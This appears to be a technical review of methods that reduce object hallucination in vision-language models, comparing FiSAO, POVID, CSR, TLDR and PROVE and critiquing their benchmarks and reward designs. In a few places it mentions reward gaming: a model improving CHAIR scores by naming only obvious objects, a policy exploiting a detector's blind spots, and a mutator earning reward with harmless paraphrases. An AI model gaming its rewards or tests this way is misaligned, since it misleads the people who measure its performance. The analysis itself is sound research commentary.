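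Researchers still use fixed datasets, increasingly without human labels. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, which builds sentence-level preference pairs by cross-checking object detectors and tries to stop the first error before others follow from it. In November 2026, *Beyond Seeing* (2026) reused the released HSA-DPO data, adding steps to validate and repair it. Its comparison with plain DPO changes both the examples and the objective, so it can't isolate the effect of severity weighting either. Fresh data also doesn't guarantee better results. In a test in *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DPO on a fixed dataset produced better captions than ordinary GRPO, though clause-level reinforcement learning beat both.

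## The model's own image encoder as a word-by-word verifier: FiSAO

FGAIF needed reward models trained on AI labels. Cui and colleagues' FiSAO (fine-grained self-alignment optimization), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, replaces them with the image encoder that a vision-language model already contains. The encoder scores each object word in an answer against the image, and PPO trains the model on those scores.

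FiSAO cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object by about a quarter. It is less clear how much scoring word by word matters, since methods that apply the same kind of score to whole sentences have done about as well.

### How an image encoder scores a word

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes the vectors of mismatched images and captions apart. Afterwards, the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits an image:

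$$s(v, w) = \frac{E_I(v) \cdot E_T(w)}{\|E_I(v)\|\,\|E_T(w)\|}$$

Here $E_I(v)$ is the vector for the image $v$, and $E_T(w)$ is the vector for the text $w$, which can be a sentence or a single word such as "fork".

LLaVA-1.5 keeps only CLIP's image network, but scoring a word also requires CLIP's text network, so "the model's own encoder" describes only half of the verifier. This hardly matters in practice because the text network is small and freely available.

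Cui and colleagues first tested the encoder on 5,000 COCO images. When they scored object words one at a time, the scores separated objects in the image from hallucinated ones. When they scored whole sentences, the ranges overlapped, and the scores had a correlation of −0.01 with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how much wording a text shares with a reference text. One likely reason is that a sentence gets a single vector, and one wrong noun among twenty correct words changes that vector only a little.

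The correlation is weak evidence, though, because BLEU and ROUGE don't measure truth. If the reference is "a woman eats lunch by a window", the incorrect caption "a woman eats lunch by a door" shares most of its words, while the correct caption "a lady having her midday meal" shares almost none. A good hallucination detector could easily be uncorrelated with either measure.

Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested sentence scores more directly. They took image descriptions from three models, including LLaVA-1.5, and labelled a sentence as hallucinated if it named an object missing from the image's labels and captions. CLIP scores distinguished hallucinated sentences from correct ones better than the models' own probabilities did, especially late in a description, where hallucinations were most common. They scored sentences rather than tokens because a token is hard to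 judge without its context. Their results show that sentence scores also contain useful information, which is consistent with the finding that word scores work.

### Rewards for the clear cases only

To set the reward for each token, Cui and colleagues compute two averages: $\mu_{\text{real}}$, the mean score of mentioned objects that are in the image, and $\mu_{\text{hal}}$, the mean score of hallucinated ones. With a margin $m$, an object word with score $s_t$ gets a reward $r_t$ as follows:

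$$r_t \ \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } s_t > \mu_{\text{real}} + m \\ < 0 & \text{if } s_t < \mu_{\text{hal}} - m \\ = 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every token that isn't an object word gets zero.

In an invented example, real objects score 62 on average, hallucinated ones score 55, and the margin is 10. The reward is positive only above 72 and negative only below 45. If "table" scores 80, "cup" 60 and "fork" 40, then "table" earns a reward, "fork" a penalty and "cup" nothing. Even an average real object and an average hallucinated object fall into the gap between the thresholds, so most object words have no direct effect on training. (A raw cosine can't exceed 1, so margins of this size only make sense after normalisation to a wider scale.)

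The margin trades the number of signals against their quality. To put rough numbers on this, suppose that both kinds of score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that 15% of the mentioned objects are hallucinated, which is close to LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I in several papers. The invented example then gives:

| Margin | Object words with a reward or penalty | Rewarded words that are real objects | Penalised words that are hallucinations |
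|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 94% | 32% |
| 10 | 20% | 95% | 39% |
| 20 | 3% | 97% | 54% |

At a margin of 10, most of the penalties fall on objects that are in the image, because real objects are much more common than hallucinated ones. Training can still work, because a hallucinated word gets a penalty about three and a half times as often as a real one and earns a reward much less often. But the undeserved penalties probably wouldn't be spread evenly. CLIP's vector describes the image as a whole, so a spoon at the edge of the frame is likely to score lower than the table, and a model could learn to stop mentioning spoons.

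The rest is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. A word with a reward of zero can still become more or less likely, because a token's advantage in PPO also depends on the rewards that come after it. A penalty for "fork" can therefore make the words leading up to it less likely too. This is often desirable, because once the model has written "a knife and a", it is already likely to write "fork".

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

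Cui and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B and InstructBLIP on 8,000 examples. For LLaVA, CHAIR-S fell from 54.3% to 39.9%. PPO without the fine-grained reward gave 55.3%, about the same as no training, so the improvement comes from the word scores, not from PPO or the extra examples.

The result depends heavily on the margin. CHAIR-S was 53.3% with a margin of 5, 39.9% with 10 and 56.5% with 20. The table above suggests that this is because a small margin produces many wrong rewards and penalties, while a large one leaves almost nothing to learn from. If the test used about 500 captions, as is common for CHAIR, each figure has a standard error of roughly two points. In that case, the improvement at 10 is clearly more than noise, but the other two results are hard to distinguish from no training.

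FiSAO works at only one of three margin settings, so the margin needs to be chosen on separate images from those used for the final score. If Cui and colleagues used the same images for both, 39.9% is too optimistic. Anyone applying FiSAO to a new model would have to find the right margin again, because a different encoder produces different scores.

CHAIR-S doesn't measure coverage, and FiSAO has no penalty for leaving objects out, so a model could easily improve its score by naming only large, obvious objects.

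### A rival trained on deliberate mistakes: POVID

In Cui and colleagues' own comparison on LLaVA, an earlier method, POVID, has a better CHAIR-S score than FiSAO (35.2% against 39.9%, where lower is better). Their claim that FiSAO surpasses preference tuning that needs additional data therefore isn't true for that metric on that model.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built POVID's preference pairs from 17,000 examples in the data used to train LLaVA. They kept the original answers as the preferred ones and used GPT-4V to create the rejected ones by inserting plausible errors: objects that often appear with those in the picture, wrong attributes and wrong relations. In one example, GPT-4V added fishing poles to an answer about two men in a small boat.

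The second source of mistakes is the model itself. During training, the procedure adds noise to the image and records which token the model now finds most likely at each position, given the correct text before it. With moderate noise, the model relies more on word patterns learned from text. Zhou, Cui and colleagues show a case where, after "there are a knife and", it rates "fork" as more likely than the correct "plate". With too much noise, it starts to write about pixels. A modified DPO loss trains the model to prefer the correct answer over both kinds of wrong answer.

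In POVID's own tests, CHAIR-S fell from 66.8% to 39.6% with GPT-4V's mistakes alone, to 50.4% with the noisy images alone, and to 31.8% with both. POVID's loss compares whole answers, but each wrong answer shares most of its words with the right one, so the training signal concentrates on the differences, much as it does with the corrected pairs in RLHF-V. The preferred answers come from data LLaVA had already trained on. That may have kept them close to what the model would write itself, which matters for DPO.

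The comparison between POVID and FiSAO is less reliable than it appears from the figures, because four papers report very different CHAIR-S scores for the same model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. One of them, *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), introduced a method called CSR.

| Source | LLaVA-1.5 7B | With POVID | With the source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
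| Zhou, Cui and colleagues | 66.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% (POVID) |
| Zhou, Fan and colleagues | 48.8% | 35.2% | 21.0% (CSR) |
| Cui and colleagues | 54.3% | 35.2% | 39.9% (FiSAO) |
| Deng and colleagues | 44.7% | not tested | 32.8% (using LLaVA's own encoder) |

Differences in the prompt, the permitted length and the sample of images can easily produce such a spread. But the CSR and FiSAO papers, which share several authors, give the same score for POVID and different scores for LLaVA, the model it started from. Most likely the POVID score was copied from one paper to the other while LLaVA was measured again. POVID and FiSAO may therefore not have been tested under the same conditions, and the true gap between them could be larger, smaller or reversed.

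The CSR paper has a similar problem. It states that most of its baseline results come from the POVID paper, but while the POPE scores match, the CHAIR scores don't. For LLaVA-1.5 trained on RLHF-V's corrections, CHAIR-S is 44.6% in the POVID paper and 29.7% in the CSR paper.

### Are words better than sentences?

CSR is the closest thing to a sentence-level FiSAO. The model writes several candidates for each sentence of a description, and each candidate $s$ gets the score

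$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

where $R_I$ is the CLIP score of the sentence, $R_T$ is the probability that the model gave it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The procedure continues from both the best and the worst candidates. When the descriptions are complete, it adds up their sentence scores, and the descriptions with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair. Zhou, Fan and colleagues ran DPO on such pairs for three rounds, using about 13,000 images and prompts each time.

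CHAIR-S fell from 48.8% to 21.0%, a much larger drop than FiSAO's. CLIP accounts for little of this drop, because ordinary self-rewarding, in which LLaVA scores its own answers without CLIP, already brought CHAIR-S down to 24.0%. CLIP looks more useful when combined with the model's own probability. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 67.5 with the CLIP score alone, to 68.5 with the model's probability alone, and to 72.4 with both.

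CLIP-guided decoding, a method from Deng and colleagues, uses CLIP scores without any training. It keeps three partial descriptions of an image, samples three possible next sentences for each, and then selects the best three of the nine results, judged almost entirely by CLIP. With SigLIP, a newer CLIP-type model, CHAIR-S fell from 44.7% to 29.7%, while coverage fell only from 81.3% to 79.0%. However, a description took 19 seconds instead of 4.

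When Deng and colleagues used LLaVA's own encoder in place of SigLIP, CHAIR-S fell to 32.8%, a relative reduction of 27%, the same as FiSAO's. This supports the idea behind FiSAO, because it shows that LLaVA's encoder can catch errors that LLaVA still makes. They suspect that training the combined model damages some of the encoder's original ability. But they got this reduction by judging whole sentences, which according to the FiSAO paper shouldn't work well.

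None of these comparisons settles whether words or sentences are better, since the training methods, data and prompts all differ. A model trained with FiSAO answers as fast as the original model, which is a practical advantage over guided decoding.

FiSAO's theorem doesn't settle the question either. Cui and colleagues prove that feedback from the encoder can improve a model that relies too little on the image, under nearly the same assumptions as an earlier theorem about CSR. In the CSR theorem, the image, prompt and answer are vectors. The correct answer is a linear function of the image and the prompt, plus noise. The model's answer, $m$, is another linear function of the two, but it gives the prompt too much weight and the image too little.

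Training then aims for the answer $y$ that maximises a mixture of two scores:

$$w\,\langle a, y \rangle - (1-w)\,\|y - m\|^2$$

The first term is the image score, where $a$ is the image's vector translated into the space of answers and $\langle a, y \rangle$ is its inner product with $y$. The second term penalises answers far from the model's own. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

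$$y = m + \frac{w}{2(1-w)}\,a$$

The image score therefore moves the answer away from $m$ in the direction of the image, and a larger $w$ moves it further. If the model neglects the image, some movement in that direction helps. The theorem states that a suitable weight gives a lower expected error than leaving the image score out, where the error measures how poorly a linear function of $y$ predicts an outcome that depends on the correct answer. (In the CSR paper, the formula and the theorem use the weight in opposite senses, so that a weight of 1 means only the image score in one and no image score in the other. This looks like a slip.)

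In this argument, $y$ is the whole answer and gets a single score, as in FiSAO's theorem. The argument doesn't involve individual tokens, so it supports visual feedback of any kind, including sentence-level or answer-level rewards, equally well. The linear set-up is also very far from a real language model, so the theorem is better read as an illustration of why the method might work than as a guarantee.

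### What "no additional data" and "token-level" mean

FiSAO relies on labelled data, although Cui and colleagues describe it as needing no additional data. It avoids preference pairs and human judgements of answers, but computing the two averages $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{hal}}$ requires knowing which of the mentioned objects are in the images. FiSAO gets this information from COCO's human labels and from Detic, an object detector that was itself trained on labelled images.

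This is a modest requirement, because the labels only set two thresholds, after which the encoder can score new images without them. Thresholds set on everyday photographs may not be right for medical scans or charts, where typical scores could be quite different. A developer would need labelled examples from the new domain to check.

"Token-level" is also an overstatement, because the rewards apply only to words on a list of objects. Cui and colleagues extended the list with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and some of the additions are odd. In such a database, one spelling can have several meanings, so a list meant to cover a computer mouse might also include words for rodents. Cui and colleagues present FiSAO as the first use of token-level rewards in vision-language models, a claim also made for TLDR, a reward model from the same month.

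Every word outside the list gets a reward of zero. If the model writes "a red cup" and the cup is blue, "cup" may earn a reward, and the error in "red" goes unpenalized. Wrong counts and positions also go unpenalized, such as "three dogs" when there are two, or "a cup on the table" when the cup is on the floor. A word's score also doesn't depend on the rest of its sentence, so "fork" could draw a penalty in "there is no fork on the table" even when the statement is true.

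Most of the corrections in RLHF-V were not about objects. The mix of errors will differ for other models, but a verifier that checks only object words probably misses a large share of their errors too.

### What CLIP misses

Extending FiSAO's list to adjectives and prepositions wouldn't be enough, because CLIP is poor at judging how words belong together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests this with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. In one part, a model sees an image of a horse eating grass and has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the captions swap attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".

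CLIP chose correctly in 56% of cases for spatial relations, 61% for verbs and 62% for attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models with different training did much better on attributes, including BLIP with 88%, but BLIP reached only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to contrastive training, in which CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If only one caption mentions a horse, CLIP can pick it from the word "horse" alone, without working out who is eating what. To check this, they shuffled the words of captions in standard image-caption matching tests, and most models lost very little accuracy. Results were similar when they cut the images into pieces and rearranged them.

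These findings help to explain why FiSAO checks one word at a time. A single word has no word order or grammar to get wrong, and recognising single objects is what contrastive training teaches best. But FiSAO can't catch errors that CLIP can't detect, and checking whole sentences instead wouldn't fix that. In tests by Deng and colleagues, CLIP-guided decoding improved LLaVA on most types of question but made it worse on spatial ones.

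Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried to fix this by continuing CLIP's training on batches with very similar images and with captions whose words had been swapped, so that recognising the objects was no longer enough. The model's understanding of relations and attributes improved considerably. They didn't use it as a verifier for generated text, but the experiment suggests that the weakness lies more in what CLIP's training required it to learn than in the comparison of two vectors.

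### Retraining the verifier

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, retrained CLIP to detect hallucinations, using labels from the vision-language model whose errors they wanted to catch. They had that model describe clean and noisy versions of images, each with a normal prompt and with one that invites speculation, which produced a wide variety of mistakes. They then split the descriptions into phrases and asked the same model whether each phrase fitted the clean image.

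Suppose that the model considers one phrase correct, with probability $p^+$, and another phrase about the same image hallucinated, with probability $p^-$. If CLIP gives these phrases the scores $c^+$ and $c^-$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\,p^+ p^- \log \sigma(c^+ - c^-)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to phrases, with more weight on pairs where the model was confident in both judgments. Two further terms enforce a minimum gap between the scores and pull the hallucinated phrases for an image closer together.

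On phrases from AMBER, the retrained verifier was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for Open-CLIP, the plain version it started from. On M-HalDetect, the figures were 72.0% and 68.9%. FG-CLIP, a version of CLIP designed to match finer details, did worse than both, with 53.1% on AMBER and 60.6% on M-HalDetect. So some ways of making CLIP more fine-grained don't help with hallucinations, at least not without adjustment.

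The gains warrant some caution. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of positives in a test set, which should be the same for every verifier tested on it. For AMBER, the reported figures imply a positive share of about 45% for FG-CLIP, 78% for plain CLIP and 87% for the retrained version, so the rows may use different definitions or ways of averaging. Zhang and colleagues also report an accuracy gain of up to 8.9%, but their table shows at most 5.5 points.

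The procedure uses the verifier while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. A count on 500 images had shown that hallucinations peak at the start of a phrase, so the procedure intervenes there. If a phrase scores too low, it tries the five most likely first tokens and keeps the version with the best score. If that version still isn't good enough, it lowers the probability of words that the model would also choose for a noisy image.

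For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of wrong objects on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, and coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. With a newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, coverage fell from 55.8% to 45.3%, a relative drop of nearly a fifth that the paper calls slight. The extra checking also slows the method, which at its strictest setting took four times as long per question as M3ID, an earlier decoding method.

The obvious next experiment would be to replace plain CLIP in FiSAO with this verifier. It would judge short phrases, so it could also penalise "a red cup" when the cup is blue, provided that retraining has taught it to tell the difference. However, the verifier learns from the model's own outputs, so if LLaVA labels the blue cup red both when it writes and when it checks, the verifier will learn the same mistake.

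*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (November 2026) changes the verifier's training examples as the verifier learns. One step alters a caption so that it no longer fits the image, and the verifier judges the altered caption and gives feedback on the mismatch. Another step uses the feedback to repair the caption, which the verifier then judges again. The mistakes adapt to the current verifier, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a fixed recipe for wrong captions, which a model can eventually learn. The experiments use a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. They address the same problem that ARO exposed four years earlier, which is that vision-language models often overlook subtle mismatches between an image and a text.

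## A reward model that labels every token: TLDR

TLDR (token-level detective reward) labels every token in an answer, including colours, numbers and prepositions, whereas FiSAO scores only the object words. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained it on a very large set of false captions, which they made by having a language model edit true ones.

On edited captions, TLDR is slightly better than an ordinary reward model at telling true from false, and it also shows which words are wrong. It is probably much worse at finding the mistakes that vision-language models make themselves. Although TLDR is called a reward model, the paper never uses its labels as rewards in reinforcement learning.

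### Making labels by editing true captions

Fu and colleagues started from two datasets. Visual Genome has about 1.7 million questions and answers on 108,077 images, and DOCCI has detailed human captions for about 15,000 more. To get more captions, they had Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only language model, combine the questions and answers about each Visual Genome image into a paragraph. That gave them about 109,000 captions that they treated as true.

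The same model then made the captions false with small edits. It had a separate prompt for each of eight error types: spatial relations ("left" becomes "right"), attributes (yellow becomes blue), attribute binding (two objects swap colours), object identity (a dog becomes a cat), counts, small background objects, visible text, and "counterfactuals", which mostly insert a negation. Another prompt checked that the new caption wasn't just a paraphrase and differed in the intended way. This produced about 658,000 false captions, plus 1.18 million false answers to the Visual Genome questions.

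The tokens then don't have to be labelled by hand. A program compares the edited text with the original and labels the changed tokens as wrong and the rest as correct.

Fu and colleagues don't give the editor the image, because they want to avoid visual biases. As a result, the editor's new text may be true of the image when it is meant to be false. One of their prompts gives "A soldier has no sword in hand" as a false version of "A soldier", although that sentence is true of most photographs of soldiers. The later check doesn't use the image either, so it can't catch such cases.

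### One verdict per token

TLDR starts from an existing vision-language model, either PaliGemma-3B or Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Fu and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a linear layer that outputs one number for each token of the answer:

$$p_k = \sigma(w \cdot h_k + b)$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector that the network computes at token $k$, $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the new layer, and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the token is correct. In PaliGemma, $h_k$ has 2,048 entries, so the new layer has only 2,049 parameters. By default, TLDR marks a token as wrong if $p_k$ is 0.5 or lower.

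Training minimises the cross-entropy over all $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[c_k \log p_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

where $c_k$ is 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. It also adjusts the connector and the language model through LoRA, a common technique that learns a compact update to each weight matrix instead of changing the matrix itself.

Fu and colleagues also trained a "naive" reward model with the same network, data and settings, but computed its loss only at the last token, with a single label for the whole answer. This comparison isolates the effect of fine-grained labels better than those in the RLHF-V and FGAIF papers, because only the number of labels per answer changes. The segment classifier of Gunjal and colleagues falls between these two models, with a label at the end of each segment.

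### Reading the accuracy figures

Fu and colleagues tested the models on edited captions from the part of DOCCI set aside for testing:

| Model | Token accuracy | Average precision on wrong tokens | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, PaliGemma-3B | 98.6% | 41.3 | 83.1% |
| Naive, PaliGemma-3B | – | – | 81.1% |
| TLDR, Llama-3.2-11B | 98.9% | 45.7 | 88.2% |
| Naive, Llama-3.2-11B | – | – | 86.7% |
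| GPT-4o with a prompt | 95.5% | 19.7 | 52.9% |

A token accuracy of 98.6% is weak evidence that a model finds errors well, because more than 95% of the tokens are correct. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 tokens are wrong. A program that marks every token as correct would be 97% accurate and find no errors. A model with 98.6% accuracy makes 14 mistakes. If they are all missed errors, it finds only 16 of the 30. If they are all false alarms, it finds all 30, but about a third of its flags are wrong. GPT-4o, for example, labels 95.5% of tokens correctly, yet its verdicts on whole answers are barely better than chance.

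The balance of correct and wrong words also depends on the task. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) presents a dataset of 156,000 texts with errors marked word by word. About 5% of the words in its captions are wrong, compared with 91% in its answers to short questions. These answers are usually a single word. A model that labelled every word as correct would be about 95% accurate on the captions and 9% accurate on the answers.

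Average precision is more informative. It ranks all tokens from most to least suspicious, calculates the share of tokens so far that are wrong at each token that is actually wrong, and averages these shares. For example, if two of ten tokens are wrong and the model ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 75%. A random ranking would score roughly the share of wrong tokens, which here is below 5%. TLDR's 41.3 and 45.7 are far better than chance, but many correct tokens still rank above wrong ones.

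### From tokens to whole answers

TLDR accepts an answer only if it accepts every token, so a single false alarm rejects a correct caption. If each correct token has a 99% chance of passing and the mistakes are independent, a correct caption passes $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time at 100 tokens and 13% of the time at 200. To pass 90% of correct 100-token captions, the model would have to be right about 99.9% of correct tokens.

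TLDR does better than this calculation suggests. With its token accuracy of 98.6%, it would pass only 24% of correct 100-token captions if its mistakes were independent. If half the test captions were correct, its whole-answer accuracy could then be at most 62%, but it reached 83.1%. Its mistakes must either cluster in a few captions or be mainly missed errors, which can't make a correct caption fail.

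TLDR's lead over the naive model is small. The percentages that Fu and colleagues report for the eight error types are consistent with a test set of about 1,100 captions, so a lead of 2 points is about 23 captions, which could be due to chance. TLDR also leads with Llama, but by less.

The differences between error types are larger. TLDR judged 90.6% of object-identity captions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the naive model, but only 60.2% of spatial captions, compared with 74.1%. It also did worse on small objects, with 75.0% against 79.0%. On the other five types, it tied or led by less than four points.

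Fu and colleagues suspect that the single-token veto is too harsh for subtle errors such as spatial ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the veto can only lower accuracy on correct captions, which should be much the same for every error type. It seems more likely that TLDR often fails to flag the wrong word when the only change is from "left" to "right". Spatial edits were also the rarest kind in the training data, but the naive model learned from the same edits and did better.

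### Uses for the verdicts

Fu and colleagues had ten models describe 800 images and used TLDR to count the errors. It flagged 1.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 17.5% of PaliGemma's. Models with fewer flagged tokens tended to score higher on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, with a correlation of 0.90 after taking logarithms of the error rates. But stronger models make fewer mistakes, so even a detector that misses most errors could produce this correlation.

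The hallucination rates TLDR measured look far too low. It flagged 3.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's captions, while the AMBER benchmark found at least one wrong object in 30.7% of descriptions by GPT-4V, a closely related model. The images and prompts differ, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold difference.

A human check on 100 samples found sentence-level false negative rates of 8.7% to 10.5%, depending on which model wrote the captions, but the paper doesn't define the rate. If it is a share of the sentences with errors, TLDR catches about nine in ten. If it is a share of all sentences, TLDR misses most errors. For Qwen2-VL-7B's captions, it flagged 0.48% of sentences and would have missed errors in another 9.8%. The low rates for other models make the second reading more plausible.

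When TLDR flagged a caption, Fu and colleagues asked the model that wrote it to correct it, either with or without a list of the suspicious words. Across three models and 60 flagged captions, the models attempted 45 corrections with the list, and human annotators judged 27 of them better than the original captions and 5 worse. Without the list, the models attempted 30 corrections, of which 8 were better and 5 were worse.

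Telling a model where to look clearly helps, although the samples are small. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang et al., 2026) found the same in a later experiment. Its detector marks incorrect phrases, names the type of error and explains it. With this feedback, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2%, and less detailed feedback helped less.

Three annotators corrected machine-written captions faster with TLDR's highlights than with only a verdict on the whole caption. They took 33 seconds on average with the highlights and 111 seconds without them, working on different captions in each condition. The annotators checked each other's corrections, but Fu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of corrections made with and without highlights. Someone who looks only at the highlighted words will finish sooner but may overlook the errors that TLDR missed.

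**Reusing the weights.** Training TLDR also changes the vision-language model it is built on. Fu and colleagues put the original output layer back and tested the result as an ordinary model. They scaled the LoRA update by a factor $\tau$, where 0 gives the original model and 1 applies the full update.

With $\tau$ = 0.25, eight of ten scores on visual tasks improved. The largest gain was Llama's on counting, from 55.0% to 67.5%. With the full update, PaliGemma's score on spatial relations fell from 78.3% to 2.1%.

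Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to TLDR's loss, which they argue automatically makes correct tokens more probable and wrong ones less probable. This is doubtful, because the loss doesn't involve the layer that produces token probabilities. If they were right, applying the full update should also help more than applying a quarter of it. A more modest explanation is that training improved the connector and the internal representation of the image, and that applying a small part of the update helps before the damage to text generation outweighs the benefit.

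The paper also reports fewer hallucinations after reusing the weights. For PaliGemma, the share of flagged captions fell from 17.5% to 4.0%. But TLDR did the flagging, so the same training produced both the captioning model and the model that evaluated it. An independent measure, ideally alongside a measure of coverage, would be much more convincing.

None of these experiments trains a policy on TLDR's token verdicts, whereas FiSAO does train one on its word scores. Fu and colleagues leave this to future work. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a similar detector for text alone, also mentions token rewards only as a possibility. A policy in training would quickly learn to exploit whatever the detector misses, so TLDR's accuracy on real mistakes matters even more for training than for the other uses.

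### Do edited captions contain realistic mistakes?

The best evidence comes from *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write captions of about 200 words for 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, film stills and screenshots. Human annotators corrected the errors, and their edits showed exactly which tokens had been wrong. Wang and colleagues then inserted new errors into the corrected captions and asked various models to mark the wrong words in both the original captions and the altered ones.

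| Model | Inserted errors: recall | Real errors: recall | Inserted errors: F1 | Real errors: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Recall is the share of wrong tokens that the model finds. All three models found most of the inserted errors but very few of the real ones. Real errors are also rarer, which lowers F1 because false alarms weigh more heavily. But rarity doesn't make an individual error harder to find, so it alone doesn't explain the gap in recall.

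The test may exaggerate the gap somewhat. The real errors all come from one strong model, whose remaining mistakes are likely to be hard to detect. A weaker captioner would also make easy ones. Wang and colleagues also tested general models with a prompt, not TLDR itself.

Wang and colleagues also criticise TLDR's editing method because the editor can't see the image, so its changes are often implausible and a detector can find them from the text alone. To avoid this, they had a second model look for the inserted errors without the image, discarded the ones it found, and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-5.2's recall on inserted errors had fallen from 0.75 to 0.53. Its recall on real errors was 0.08, so removing the obvious edits closed only about a third of the gap.

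TLDR may therefore have learned partly to recognise odd text, which is the reliance on language that Fu and colleagues wanted to reduce. An easy check would be to run it without the image and measure the drop in accuracy, but the paper doesn't include this test.

Park and colleagues tried to make inserted errors more realistic by basing them on known weaknesses of vision-language models. For example, if an image contains a glass window and a wooden shelf, they might change the caption to mention a glass shelf. They also used some wrong answers that LLaVA and InstructBLIP had given. *ZINA* (2025) reports that its own synthetic errors are similar in length to real ones for most error types, though that doesn't make them equally hard to find.

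Artificial errors in a benchmark can show which detector is better, but not how many real errors it will catch. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had people deliberately write wrong answers to questions about images, and compared these with 18,400 answers from five models. Ten judge models got similar relative scores on both, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92 depending on which model wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues also found that models ranked nearly the same by F1 on inserted and real errors, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

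Artificial errors seem less useful for training when human labels are available. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark hallucinated phrases. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one entry, a classifier that works much like TLDR, with a small output layer on top of a 4-billion-parameter model. Schwartz trained it on about 15,000 model outputs in which people had marked the errors. Adding about 67,500 edited captions raised its correlation with the human labels only from 0.451 to 0.457, which is well within the noise of a single training run.

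The same classifier did clearly better than a 397-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. This supports labelling every token and suggests that TLDR's main weakness is its data. But human labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues paid 17 yuan for each caption with errors and 12 yuan for each one without errors. Jin and colleagues compromise by having Gemini-3-Pro insert errors into a model's correct answers and mark the existing errors in its wrong ones.

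### Edits that adapt to the verifier: PROVE

Fu and colleagues made their edits once, before training, whereas PROVE, the method in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, keeps making new ones in a loop that alters, judges and repairs captions. A single model acts as mutator, verifier and repairer, with a separate prompt for each role. The mutator changes one object, attribute, count or relation at a time.

Let $a_1$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the altered caption and 0 if it rejects it, and let $a_2$ be the same for the repaired caption. The rewards are

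$$r_{\text{mutator}} = a_1 + 0.5\,(1-a_2) - 0.3\,C_M, \qquad r_{\text{repairer}} = 0.8\,a_2 + 0.7\,|a_1-a_2| - 0.3\,C_R$$

where $C_M$ and $C_R$ grow with the amount of text changed. The mutator earns most when its error fools the verifier and survives the repair. The repairer earns most when the verifier rejects the altered caption and accepts the repaired one. Training uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The verifier has no reward of its own and improves only because all three roles share the same weights.

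The mutator can earn reward without introducing an error. If it changes "sofa" to "couch", the caption is still true, but the mutator is rewarded when the verifier correctly accepts it. In practice, such edits did not become more common during training. In an audit with labels from outside the training loop, the share of edits that introduced a real, local error rose from 82.4% to 92.1%, and the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of captions rose from 75.8% to 83.6%.

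PROVE raised the average score from 83.2 to 86.9 on four benchmarks, including ARO, that test whether a model notices small differences between captions. The most relevant comparison for TLDR is with edits made once and reused throughout, which reached 85.0, about half the gain. Learning from a larger model's judgements reached 86.3. PROVE leads that method by 0.6 points, only about twice the variation between PROVE's own training runs. PROVE used 88 GPU-hours, compared with 73 for the larger model's judgements and 48 for the fixed edits.

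The improvement is also fairly narrow. When the mutator couldn't make one type of edit, the gain on that type was about half as large. The POPE score hardly changed, and the score on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification, fell by two points.

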